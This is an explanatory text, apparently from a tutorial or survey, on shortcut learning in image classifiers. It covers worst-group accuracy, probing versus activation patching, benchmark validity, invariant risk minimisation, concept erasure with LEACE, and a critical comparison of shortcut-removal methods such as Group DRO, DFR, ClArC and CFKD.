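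Average group accuracy can mislead too, since a classifier that guesses at random also scores 50%. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) follows common practice by reporting worst-group accuracy as its main measure, alongside average accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports the gap between the two, which is 98 points in the example. A small gap is a good sign only if worst-group accuracy is also high, because random guessing has no gap.

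All these measures depend on how researchers group the pictures. If they group them by background but the classifier relies on a photographer's watermark, it might still score well in every group.

The groups that matter most are often small, so their measured accuracies are uncertain. For a measured accuracy *p* on *n* pictures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 60% accuracy, it is about ±7.5 points with 165 pictures and about ±34 points with 8, though the formula is only rough for such a small group. With 8 pictures, one more correct answer raises the accuracy by 12.5 points, so a large reported improvement may be luck.

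Taking the lowest of several uncertain accuracies biases the result downward. If a classifier is truly 80% accurate in each of two groups, and each group has 8 test pictures, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 72%. Choosing the best of many models by their worst-group accuracy can bias the result upward, because it favours models that got a few pictures right by chance.

The number of test pictures limits what anyone can claim about a shortcut being gone. A classifier with a true accuracy of only 69% on pictures of cows on sand would get 8 out of 8 right about one time in twenty. If a classifier gets 165 out of 165 right, the same reasoning puts its true accuracy at about 98% or more. To show that the error rate is below one in a thousand, a team would need the classifier to label about 3,000 such pictures without a mistake. Even that would show only that the classifier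 is accurate on cows on sand, not that it ignores the sand.

### Readable or used?

A classifier can ignore a cue that is readable from its representation, for example if its last layer gives the ground a weight of zero. Researchers read cues with probes, which are simple predictors fitted to the representation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can be equally accurate while reading different parts of the representation, and that their accuracy doesn't show which part, if any, the classifier uses.

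Researchers can test whether a network uses part of its internal state by changing that part, leaving the rest alone and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose a network stores the ground in an image twice, as *g*₁ and *g*₂, and the animal's shape as *s*, and its score for "cow" is *s* + 3*g*₂. A probe can read the ground perfectly from *g*₁, even though only changes to *g*₂ affect the score.

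In activation patching, researchers run the network on two pictures and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied this technique to vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tiles that showed the objects, yet replacing those tiles' states had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same tiles strongly influenced the answer, although probes could read the count only poorly. A probe can therefore detect information that doesn't affect the answer in one layer and miss an important cue in another.

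### Cues that spread through the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used a similar intervention to find out for how many layers a cue's influence stays at the cue's location. They ran pairs of pictures that differed only in a cue, such as the background behind a bird, through the same network. At each layer, they replaced the states at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue, then let the network finish. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 5 with the water and 2 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, it has removed 90% of the cue's effect. A replacement at a late layer might only lower it to 4.7, removing 10%.

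Wang and Lu tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and a second object. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, the replacement eventually stopped working and did not recover, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. They call this "evidence lock-in". By then, the cue's traces had usually spread beyond its original location.

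The paper's subtitle is that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", where "removed" means that Wang and Lu took the cue out of one location inside the network after other parts had already received its information. The cue was still in the picture. Some continued use is expected, because later layers combine information from across the picture, and Wang and Lu claim only that the cue's original location no longer controls its effect. They also kept only pairs in which the cue had a clear effect to begin with.

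Timing does matter for correction. The best layer for a correction came before lock-in in 83% to 91% of cases, and worst-group accuracy was 6 to 9 points higher with the best early correction than with the best late one. Wang and Lu therefore trained an add-on that chooses a layer for each picture and reconstructs that layer's states as if the cue were absent. The add-on raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8%, but it needs a mask showing where the cue is.

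The study also measured how much of the cue's effect remained after various corrections, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest error, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds, but 0.64 of the effect remained. The scale is approximate, because an uncorrected network should score 1 by definition, but the ordinarily trained one scored 0.89. Even so, the result suggests that a classifier can do well on its worst group while the background still influences it considerably.

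### Do shortcut benchmarks agree?

Researchers usually compare removal methods on benchmarks such as Waterbirds, and a good benchmark should help engineers choose a method for their own data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that published results for 22 methods often disagreed from one benchmark to another. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only the last layer, came second to last on NICO++, a set of objects photographed in different contexts. Across all methods, worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The methods' scores were spread out by about 6 points on both, so the disagreement wasn't caused by every method reaching the top of one scale.

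Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar shortcut problem should rank methods similarly. To measure how similar the problems are, they train two networks on each benchmark, one in the ordinary way and one with extra weight on pictures from small groups. *K* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two networks give the correct labels in the worst group, and it is high when the shortcut is a main source of difficulty. It was 2.39 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The two benchmarks that disagreed so strongly were therefore testing for different problems.

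ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three requirements. Ordinary training gave nearly the same accuracy in each of its groups, so it had no real worst group to improve. MultiNLI, a text benchmark, met the first two requirements but not the third. Waterbirds tied for the best result on the third with Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds that the researchers had made as a check. The two probably agree partly because they are so similar.

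For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating *K* and choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. This gave the best result for five of eight test datasets, but the gains could be small. On Dollar Street, a set of household objects from around the world, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.65% with the usual choice to 59.25%. Rankings are also unstable within a single benchmark. In the researchers' own runs, a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds.

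Waterbirds and CelebA are still used, for example in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. But Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using CelebA because its gender labels could reinforce harmful views. Their validity tests all need group labels, so the tests can't assess a benchmark for shortcuts that nobody has identified.

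## Can training data alone show which features are shortcuts?

Pictures and labels alone can't show which features are shortcuts. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that for any process that produces pictures and labels, a second process could have produced exactly the same ones with different core features, at least one of which is a shortcut in the first process. This holds for any number of pictures and any learning algorithm. To tell the two processes apart, engineers need something more, such as a record of where each picture came from or an assumption about what shortcuts are like.

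### Two processes, one dataset

Lin and colleagues give an example using pictures of handwritten zeros and ones, coloured red or green. The digit's shape and its colour each predict the picture's label imperfectly. Half the pictures come from each of two environments.

In the first process, shape is the core feature and matches the label in 75% of pictures in both environments. Colour is the shortcut and matches the label in 80% of pictures in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second process, colour is the core feature and matches the label in 85% of pictures in both environments. Shape is the shortcut and matches the label in 80% of pictures in one environment and 70% in the other.

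Pooling the environments averages the shortcut's two rates. Colour in the first process comes out at 85%, and shape in the second at 75%, which are exactly the rates these cues have when they are core. In both processes, errors in shape and colour are also independent of each other once the label is known, so every combination is equally common too. With 5,000 pictures from each environment, the expected counts are:

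| Cues that match the label | First process, environment 1 | First process, environment 2 | Second process, environment 1 | Second process, environment 2 | Pooled, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

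Someone who has only the last column can't tell which process produced it, and more pictures would only give a more precise estimate of the same proportions. The difference is easy to see when the environments are kept separate. In the first process, shape is right 3,750 times in each environment, while colour is right 4,000 times in one and 4,500 in the other.

The theorem also covers the cows and camels, where the animal's shape fits the label in every picture and the ground fits it in only 90%. The shape's greater reliability doesn't show that it is the core feature, because the same data could come from a process that chooses the label from the ground, with 10% errors, and then draws an animal to fit the label. Lin and colleagues count a feature as core if it directly causes the label, so in that process the ground would be core and the animal's shape would be a shortcut. People can rule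 this process out only because of what they already know about cows.

### Invariant risk minimisation

If engineers know the environments, they can look for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced the cows and camels example. IRM looks for a representation for which the same last layer is optimal in every environment.

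In the first digit process, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single last layer can assign the right probabilities in both using colour. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each environment, so the same last layer works for both. IRM therefore selects shape, even though colour is more accurate in training.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the method as follows, where Φ turns a picture into its representation, *β* is the last layer, *E* is the number of environments and *R*ᵉ is the average error in environment *e*:

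minimise (1/*E*) Σₑ *R*ᵉ(Φ, *β*) over Φ and *β*, provided that *β* minimises *R*ᵉ(Φ, ·) in every environment *e*.

This is hard to solve, because checking the condition means finding the best last layer for each environment every time Φ changes. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise (1/*E*) Σₑ [*R*ᵉ(Φ, *β*) + *λ*‖∇*R*ᵉ(Φ, *β*)‖²].

The gradient ∇ measures how much a small change to *β* would reduce the error in that environment. A network that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, so both gradients are nonzero and the penalty is positive. The number *λ* scales the penalty.

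Lin and colleagues built both versions of the digit dataset and tested networks on pictures where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Networks with ordinary training scored 14.5% when colour was the shortcut and 80.1% when colour was the core feature, because they relied on colour both times. IRM, which used the environment labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Networks given only the core feature scored 72.1% and 85.0%, so IRM came fairly close to the best possible result.

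IRM can fail on problems that are almost as simple. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes a case where the core feature disagrees with the label in 10% of pictures, and the shortcut disagrees with it in 20% of pictures in one environment and 25% in the other. These two environments contain enough information to find every invariant predictor. Yet the practical version of IRM produces a predictor that depends on the shortcut even more than the one from ordinary training. Adding any number of environments in which the shortcut disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time does not change the result. The penalty only approximates the original condition, and here it allows predictors that the condition would exclude.

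Even the exact condition isn't enough when there are few environments and many shortcuts. Suppose the ground and the lighting both predict the animal, with strengths 1 and 2 in one country and 2 and 1 in another. Each cue's strength varies, but their sum has strength 3 in both countries, so a classifier that adds them relies on a stable shortcut. A third country where both strengths are 1 would expose the shortcut, because the sum there would be 2.

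Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this for a model in which the features follow normal distributions and combine linearly to form the picture. With unlimited pictures from each environment, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only core features if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, IRM relies on shortcuts, and some classifier that uses only shortcuts has a lower training error than the best one that uses only core features.

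Their result for nonlinear models is worse for IRM. They show that a classifier can satisfy the penalised objective almost perfectly and behave almost exactly like the ideal classifier on the training environments, yet still rely on the shortcut in environments that are different enough. If the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses there, the classifier's accuracy is close to zero. They don't show that training will find such a classifier, but experiments haven't been very encouraging either. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) reports that a careful comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ordinary training on new environments.

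### How different the environments must be

Ten hospitals that all mark their X-rays the same way provide no more information about the marker than one hospital does. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much environments, such as hospitals, differ, and calls this environment diversity, *γ*. To compute it, one holds the core features fixed, averages each shortcut feature within each environment, and takes the largest difference between any two environments. *γ* is the root mean square of that difference over all values of the core features.

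They also define an invariance gap, which measures whether a candidate set of features *V* predicts the label in the same way everywhere:

gap(*V*) = the maximum over pairs of environments *e* and *e*′ of E[*D*(*P*ₑ(label | *V*) ‖ *P*ₑ′(label | *V*))].

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. In the first digit process, the gap is zero for shape and about 0.044 for colour. This criterion can identify the core features only if no other candidate of the same dimension also has a gap of zero.

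Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which this holds, for a linear model with normally distributed noise. They assume that the label is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise, and that the core features have the same distribution in every environment. The shortcut features equal the label times a list of strengths, *μ*ₑ, plus noise, and only these strengths differ between environments. Let *d* be the number of dimensions in total and *k* the number of core ones. The condition is that the matrix

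*F* = Σ (*μ*ₑ − *μ*ₑ′)(*μ*ₑ − *μ*ₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments,

has rank *d* − *k*. In other words, the differences between environments must cover every shortcut direction, so that no combination of shortcuts stays constant as the ground and lighting did. The core features are then identifiable except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly.

*E* environments give at most *E* − 1 independent differences, so the condition requires at least *d* − *k* + 1 environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. If 700 of a representation's 768 dimensions were shortcuts, the condition would require 701 environments, more separate sources than most image collections could provide. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments can be enough if the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

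In a more restricted version of the model, when the environments differ in every shortcut direction, the number of pictures needed per environment is proportional to *k*(*d* − *k*)/(*Eγ*²). Halving the diversity *γ* therefore quadruples the number of pictures needed, and if the strengths don't vary at all, no number is enough.

Computing time may be another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct problems where an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a moderate number of pictures, but any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. They don't derive that assumption from established results, and it concerns worst cases, so it is weak evidence about typical photographs.

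In experiments on coloured digits, the worst-group accuracy of invariant risk minimization (IRM) rose from 61% to 84% as the environments went from identical to very different. But the accuracy of ordinary training rose from 54% to 76% on the same data, so most of the improvement came from the data rather than from IRM.

### Guessing the environments

Many collections have no record of where each picture came from. Creager and colleagues proposed inferring environments from the pictures and labels. They train a network in the ordinary way, then sort the pictures into two environments so that the relation between the network's features and the label differs as much as possible between them. They then train a second network on these environments with an invariant method. If the first network uses only the shortcut, the best split separates pictures in which the shortcut matches the label from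 those in which it doesn't. On Waterbirds, the split came close to this, and the method raised worst-group accuracy by 18% over ordinary training.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method adds the assumption that whatever ordinary training learns first is the shortcut. On Lin and colleagues' two datasets of digits, environment inference scored 67.2% when colour was the shortcut but only 17.8% when colour was the core feature and the assumption was wrong. In the second case, the first network learned colour, so the method treated colour as a shortcut and trained the second network to ignore it.

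An algorithm that can sort pictures into environments freely can make any imperfect feature look unstable. If it puts all the digits whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in another, shape always predicts the label correctly in the first and never in the second. Lin and colleagues therefore infer environments only from additional information about each picture, such as its date or location. They prove that their method works only if this information meets two conditions. First, it must not help predict the label once the core features are known. Second, for every shortcut, it must allow some split of the pictures across which the shortcut's relation to the label changes.

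A hospital's name could fail the first condition if the same shadow on an X-ray more often means cancer at a specialist clinic than elsewhere. Lin and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained a land-cover classifier on satellite data from outside Africa and tested it on Africa. Their method scored 66.1% when the additional information was location and 62.5% when it was climate, which itself helps to predict what grows on the land.

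More annotations for each picture can help, even if nobody identifies the shortcut. On celebrity photographs where smiling correlated with gender, ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. A method that used additional annotations had the same accuracy with one, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 75.0% with environments based on gender.

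### When the cue and the label always coincide

Suppose every cow in every training environment stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that uses the animal's shape and one that uses the background would then both label every training image correctly, so comparing environments can't show which feature is the shortcut.

IRM can also fail to remove a shortcut that matches the label imperfectly. If colour matched the digit's label 85% of the time in both environments and shape matched it 75% of the time in both, each would have an invariance gap of zero. A classifier trained with IRM would keep using colour because it lowers the error. These methods can detect a shortcut only if its relation to the label varies across the training environments. Even then, a feature that is stable across those environments may not be stable elsewhere.

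Training still produces a network that follows some rule. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on stacked pictures relied on the digit, the simpler feature, and they would presumably have done the same if the goal had been to classify digits. So when a network trained on such data uses the core feature, it does so because of its own bias rather than evidence in the data.

Only knowledge from outside the training data can show whether a classifier should recognise cows by their shape or by the ground they stand on. A person can supply that knowledge by outlining the animals, stating that the ground doesn't matter, or adding a photograph of a cow on a beach. Another model can also pass it on. The two rules give different labels for the beach photograph, but the photograph supports the shape rule only because a person who knows cows labels it "cow". A network may also memorise the photograph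 instead of learning to use shape.

### Erasing a cue from the representation

Once someone has named a cue, engineers can try to erase it from a network's representation. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for linear predictors, such as a network's last layer. It proves that such a predictor can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex measure, exactly when the average representation is the same for pictures with the cue as for pictures without it. The smallest edit that achieves this is

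*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*),

where *m* is the average representation, *W* rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the directions that correlate with the cue, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The collection of 2,000 cows and camels, 90% of them on their usual ground, shows the effect. Let the representation be two numbers: *s*, which is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and *g*, which is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Erasing the ground turns *g* into 0 and *s* into *s* − 0.8*g*:

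| Group | Pictures | First number before | First number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 900 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cows on sand | 100 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Camels on grass | 100 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Camels on sand | 900 | −1 | −0.2 |

The average is now zero on both grass and sand, as the guarantee requires. But the guarantee covers only loss, not accuracy, and the number's sign still identifies the animal, so it still predicts the ground correctly nine times in ten. Among cows alone, the number identifies the ground every time. The number also depends more on the ground than before. Replacing grass with sand under a cow used to leave *s* unchanged, but now changes the number from 0.2 to 1.8.

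He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that part of this is unavoidable. If the cue correlates with the label, any representation that meets the guarantee and has a different average for each label leaves the cue linearly readable among pictures with at least one of the labels.

Erasure also makes the usual pictures harder to classify. The gap between cows on grass and camels on sand shrank from 2 to 0.4, so a little noise could now cause errors. He and colleagues describe this loss using *β*, the share of grass pictures that show cows minus the share of sand pictures that do, which is 0.8 in this example. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the separation between the usual groups is multiplied by 1 − *β*. Suppose a classifier gives a cow a higher "cow" score than a camel on the same ground 95% of the time. The formula then predicts that a cow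 on grass will outscore a camel on sand only 63% of the time. As *β* approaches 1, this falls to chance level, 50%. When every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, the average over grass pictures is also the average over cows, so erasing the ground removes all linear evidence of the animal.

He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays to measure how erasing a shortcut affects diagnosis. To protect patients' privacy, they wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Doctors often use chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and the tube is a known shortcut for diagnosing one. After the researchers erased this information, a linear classifier's probability of ranking an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The tube was also still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, where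 the probability of ranking an X-ray with a tube above one without fell from 0.870 to 0.771.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors or new pictures. Linear predictors recovered the erased attributes with scores of only 0.54 to 0.55 on celebrity faces that the researchers hadn't used to fit the eraser, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90 on the same faces. *LEACE* conjectures that it is infeasible to block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

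To reduce the loss in performance, He and colleagues erased only the differences that the tube makes among patients with the same diagnosis and kept those that follow from the diagnosis itself. The linear classifier then scored 0.865 instead of 0.731, and the tube could be detected within each diagnosis about as well as before, at 0.767. This variant needs X-rays with and without a tube for each diagnosis, so it would find no differences to remove if tube and diagnosis always coincided.

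## How far can a known shortcut be removed?

Engineers who know about a shortcut can usually weaken it. How much they can weaken it depends largely on how many images they have in which the cue and the label disagree. With about 2,400 such images, a bird classifier became almost equally accurate on both backgrounds. With 16 or fewer, even the best methods left large errors on some datasets, and some methods reduced accuracy on the group where the classifier already did worst.

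Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five removal methods under these harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their training sets had 800 images. A cow-and-camel set of that size with the same proportions would contain 392 cows on grass, 8 cows on sand, 8 camels on grass and 392 camels on sand.

### Balancing the data

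The simplest remedy is to make the four groups the same size. With these 800 images, engineers could keep all 16 exceptions and 8 images from each large group, but they would throw away the other 768. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, similarly warn that deleting every image that contains an unwanted cue also removes useful features, which does the most harm when there are few images.

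Engineers could instead repeat each exception 49 times. All four groups would then count equally, but the training set would still contain only eight different pictures of cows on sand, and the network could memorise them. Where possible, collecting or making new exceptions avoids both problems. In every case, someone has to know which group each image belongs to.

### Optimising for the worst group

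Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the images but changes the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which the 16 exceptions have a weight of only 2%. Group DRO minimises the highest of the group losses:

minimise max over groups *g* of *L*_g(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the network's weights and *L*_g is the average loss in group *g*.

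Suppose a network that uses the ground has a loss of 0.02 on the usual images and 3.9 on the exceptions, while one that uses the animal's shape has a loss of 0.3 in every group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is 0.10 for the ground and 0.3 for the shape, so it favours the ground. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, which is 3.9 for the ground and 0.3 for the shape, so it favours the shape. In practice, each training step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those with high losses in earlier steps, which is more stable than training only on the group with the highest loss.

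Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the exceptions to the shortcut. Their loss then falls to zero, and Group DRO has nothing left to correct. Delzer and Bender explain that the method therefore needs strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and an early end to training. Engineers can also add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, where *C* is a constant they choose. This term is seven times larger for 8 images than for 392, so small groups count for more in training. Group DRO requires a group label for every training and validation image.

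### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested deep feature reweighting (DFR) on Waterbirds. DFR freezes all but the last layer of a trained network, then retrains that layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The background doesn't predict the type of bird in this set, so the last layer should give more weight to the features that represent the bird. Engineers need group labels only for the small set and for the images they use to choose a final model.

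DFR assumes that the frozen layers have already learned the core feature, and the XOR theorem shows that a shortcut can suppress that feature when exceptions are very rare. Even a learned core feature may be hard to separate from the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined a skin cancer classifier that used coloured patches, which appeared only in pictures of benign growths. For each number in the representation, they measured how much of its heatmap fell on the patch. Some numbers responded mainly to the patch and others to the growth, but a third kind switched between patch and growth from picture to picture.

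Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this classifier's worst-group accuracy from 37% to 51%. Disabling the units that responded mainly to the patch before retraining raised it to 56%. Neither step can separate the patch from the growth within a unit that responds to both.

### Removing the shortcut's direction

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) methods estimate a direction in the representation that corresponds to the shortcut. One way is to subtract the average representation of images without the shortcut from the average of images with it. Both sets of images should come from the same class.

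The cow and camel example shows why. Let *s* be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let *g* be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Among cows alone, the average of (*s*, *g*) is (1, 1) on grass and (1, −1) on sand, so the difference points along *g*, as it should. Across all 800 images, the average is (0.96, 1) on grass and (−0.96, −1) on sand, so the difference has nearly equal components along *s* and *g*.

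P-ClArC, the projective version, replaces each representation *a* with

*a* − *v*(*v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*)),

where *v* is the shortcut's direction, scaled to length 1, and *z* is the average representation of images without the shortcut. If *v* points along *g*, every image ends up with the same value for the ground and keeps its value for the animal. If engineers use the mixed direction instead, the only information left is roughly 0.72*s* − 0.69*g*. This is 0.03 for a cow on grass and −0.03 for a camel on sand, so the projection has removed nearly all the difference between the usual cows and the usual camels.

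RR-ClArC, the "right reason" version, adds a penalty to the loss and trains the network further:

loss = cross-entropy + *λ*(∇score · *v*)².

The term in brackets measures how quickly the score changes when the representation moves along *v*. If a network's score for "cow" is *s* + 3*g*, the term is 3 and the penalty is 9*λ*. Reducing the weight on the ground from 3 to 0.3 cuts the penalty to 0.09*λ*. Engineers choose *λ*, which sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy.

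Both versions need sample images labeled for the shortcut, including at least one class that appears both with and without it. They also assume that a single direction captures the shortcut and that the core feature lies in other directions. The last representation in Delzer and Bender's networks has 512 numbers, so 8 exceptions per group leave that direction uncertain. Anders and colleagues, who introduced P-ClArC, claim only that their methods "significantly reduce" a model's dependence on such cues.

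### Adding edited images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates training pictures in which the shortcut fails. An image generator makes small changes to a training picture until the classifier gives it a different label. A classifier that relies on the ground, for example, might relabel a camel as "cow" once the generator has turned the sand into grass. A teacher, either a person or another model, then checks whether the edited picture still shows a camel. If it does, the picture joins the training set with the label "camel". If the generator has changed the animal itself, Delzer and Bender's version discards the picture. The classifier then trains on the enlarged set.

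The teacher only has to recognise the animal and doesn't need to know about the shortcut. CFKD also works when every cow in the original data stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, because the teacher supplies the knowledge missing from the data. The other four methods can't be used in that case.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested how much the teacher matters. On simple artificial images, the classifier improved whether a person, a model trained on unbiased data or an automatic check of which pixels had changed served as the teacher. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance level, so the extra pictures alone did not explain the improvement.

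The image generator matters too. On artificial images, the classifier started with an average group accuracy of 51.1%. Two of the four generators left this unchanged, and the other two raised it to 88.1% and 94.5%.

### The comparison with eight exceptions per group

Delzer and Bender used five datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
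| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Whether a celebrity is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains cancer | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images, as in the collection of 800 cows and camels, so there are two small groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split between the shortcut's two values and 98% of the other class shares one value, so there is only one small group. Each small group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. The researchers used the validation sets, which had 200 images each, to choose settings, and the test sets were much larger. For Follicles, they used the 1,507 available images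 in their natural proportions.

The researchers trained one network from scratch in the ordinary way for each dataset version, then tried to correct it with each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
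| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
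| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD had the highest worst-group accuracy in four of the nine cases and RR-ClArC in three. Across all nine, CFKD averaged 63.4% and RR-ClArC 60.5%, compared with 22.3% before correction. Group DRO and P-ClArC both averaged about 48%, and DFR 36%. CFKD had a larger lead in average group accuracy, the study's main measure, where it came first in six cases and averaged 84.1%, against 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 64.7% before correction.

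CFKD's largest improvement was on symmetric Squares, where worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 88.3%. Only two brightness values matter in these images, so the researchers could map the classifier's decision for every combination of them. The original classifier relied almost entirely on the background. After CFKD, it relied mostly on the small square, although its decision boundary still deviated slightly from the ideal.

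On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% and left average group accuracy at 75.4%, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. The researchers could not explain CFKD's failure. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the changes made medical sense. Group DRO also lowered worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling, as did DFR on symmetric Blond.

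### Was the comparison fair?

Bender helped develop CFKD, and both researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper that extended it. They ran CFKD largely with its default settings but searched much more widely for good settings for the two ClArC methods, so extra tuning doesn't explain CFKD's lead.

A more serious concern is that the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which none of the other methods had. An engineer with enough balanced data to train such a teacher could use it as the classifier. In practice the teacher would usually be a person, but CFKD made four edited pictures for each training and validation image, so that person would have to judge about 4,000 pictures for most of these datasets. The other methods also had an advantage, because they received perfect group labels.

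Delzer and Bender's comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender took DFR's balanced set from the original training images so that every method would start with the same data. For most datasets, this set had 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before retraining. The loss was therefore close to zero, and retraining barely changed the weights. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right, DFR achieved the best worst-group accuracy of all five methods. Its poor results on the other datasets are therefore weak evidence about how it performs with fresh data.

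Group DRO had a similar problem. Engineers normally use it from the start of training, but here it was used to correct networks that had often already memorised the exceptions.

The validation sets were also so small that luck could affect which settings looked best. Suppose a network gets 40% of the images right in each of two small groups. With two validation images per group, it has a 2.6% chance of getting all four right (0.4⁴). Among 100 such networks with independent errors, two or three would appear perfect in both groups. This mattered most for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, because the researchers tried so many settings for them. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, a projection after the first layer did best on the validation images, but one after the sixth would have done better on the test images.

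Bender and colleagues report results for Follicles and for symmetric Squares, Smiling, Blond and Camelyon17. Their average group accuracies for DFR differ from the 2026 figures by 4 to 9 points on four of these five datasets. The accuracies for Group DRO, P-ClArC and CFKD are identical in both papers, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

### When the group labels are uncertain

Four of the five methods need group labels, which most image collections lack. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut to look for. Some other methods try to do without group labels.

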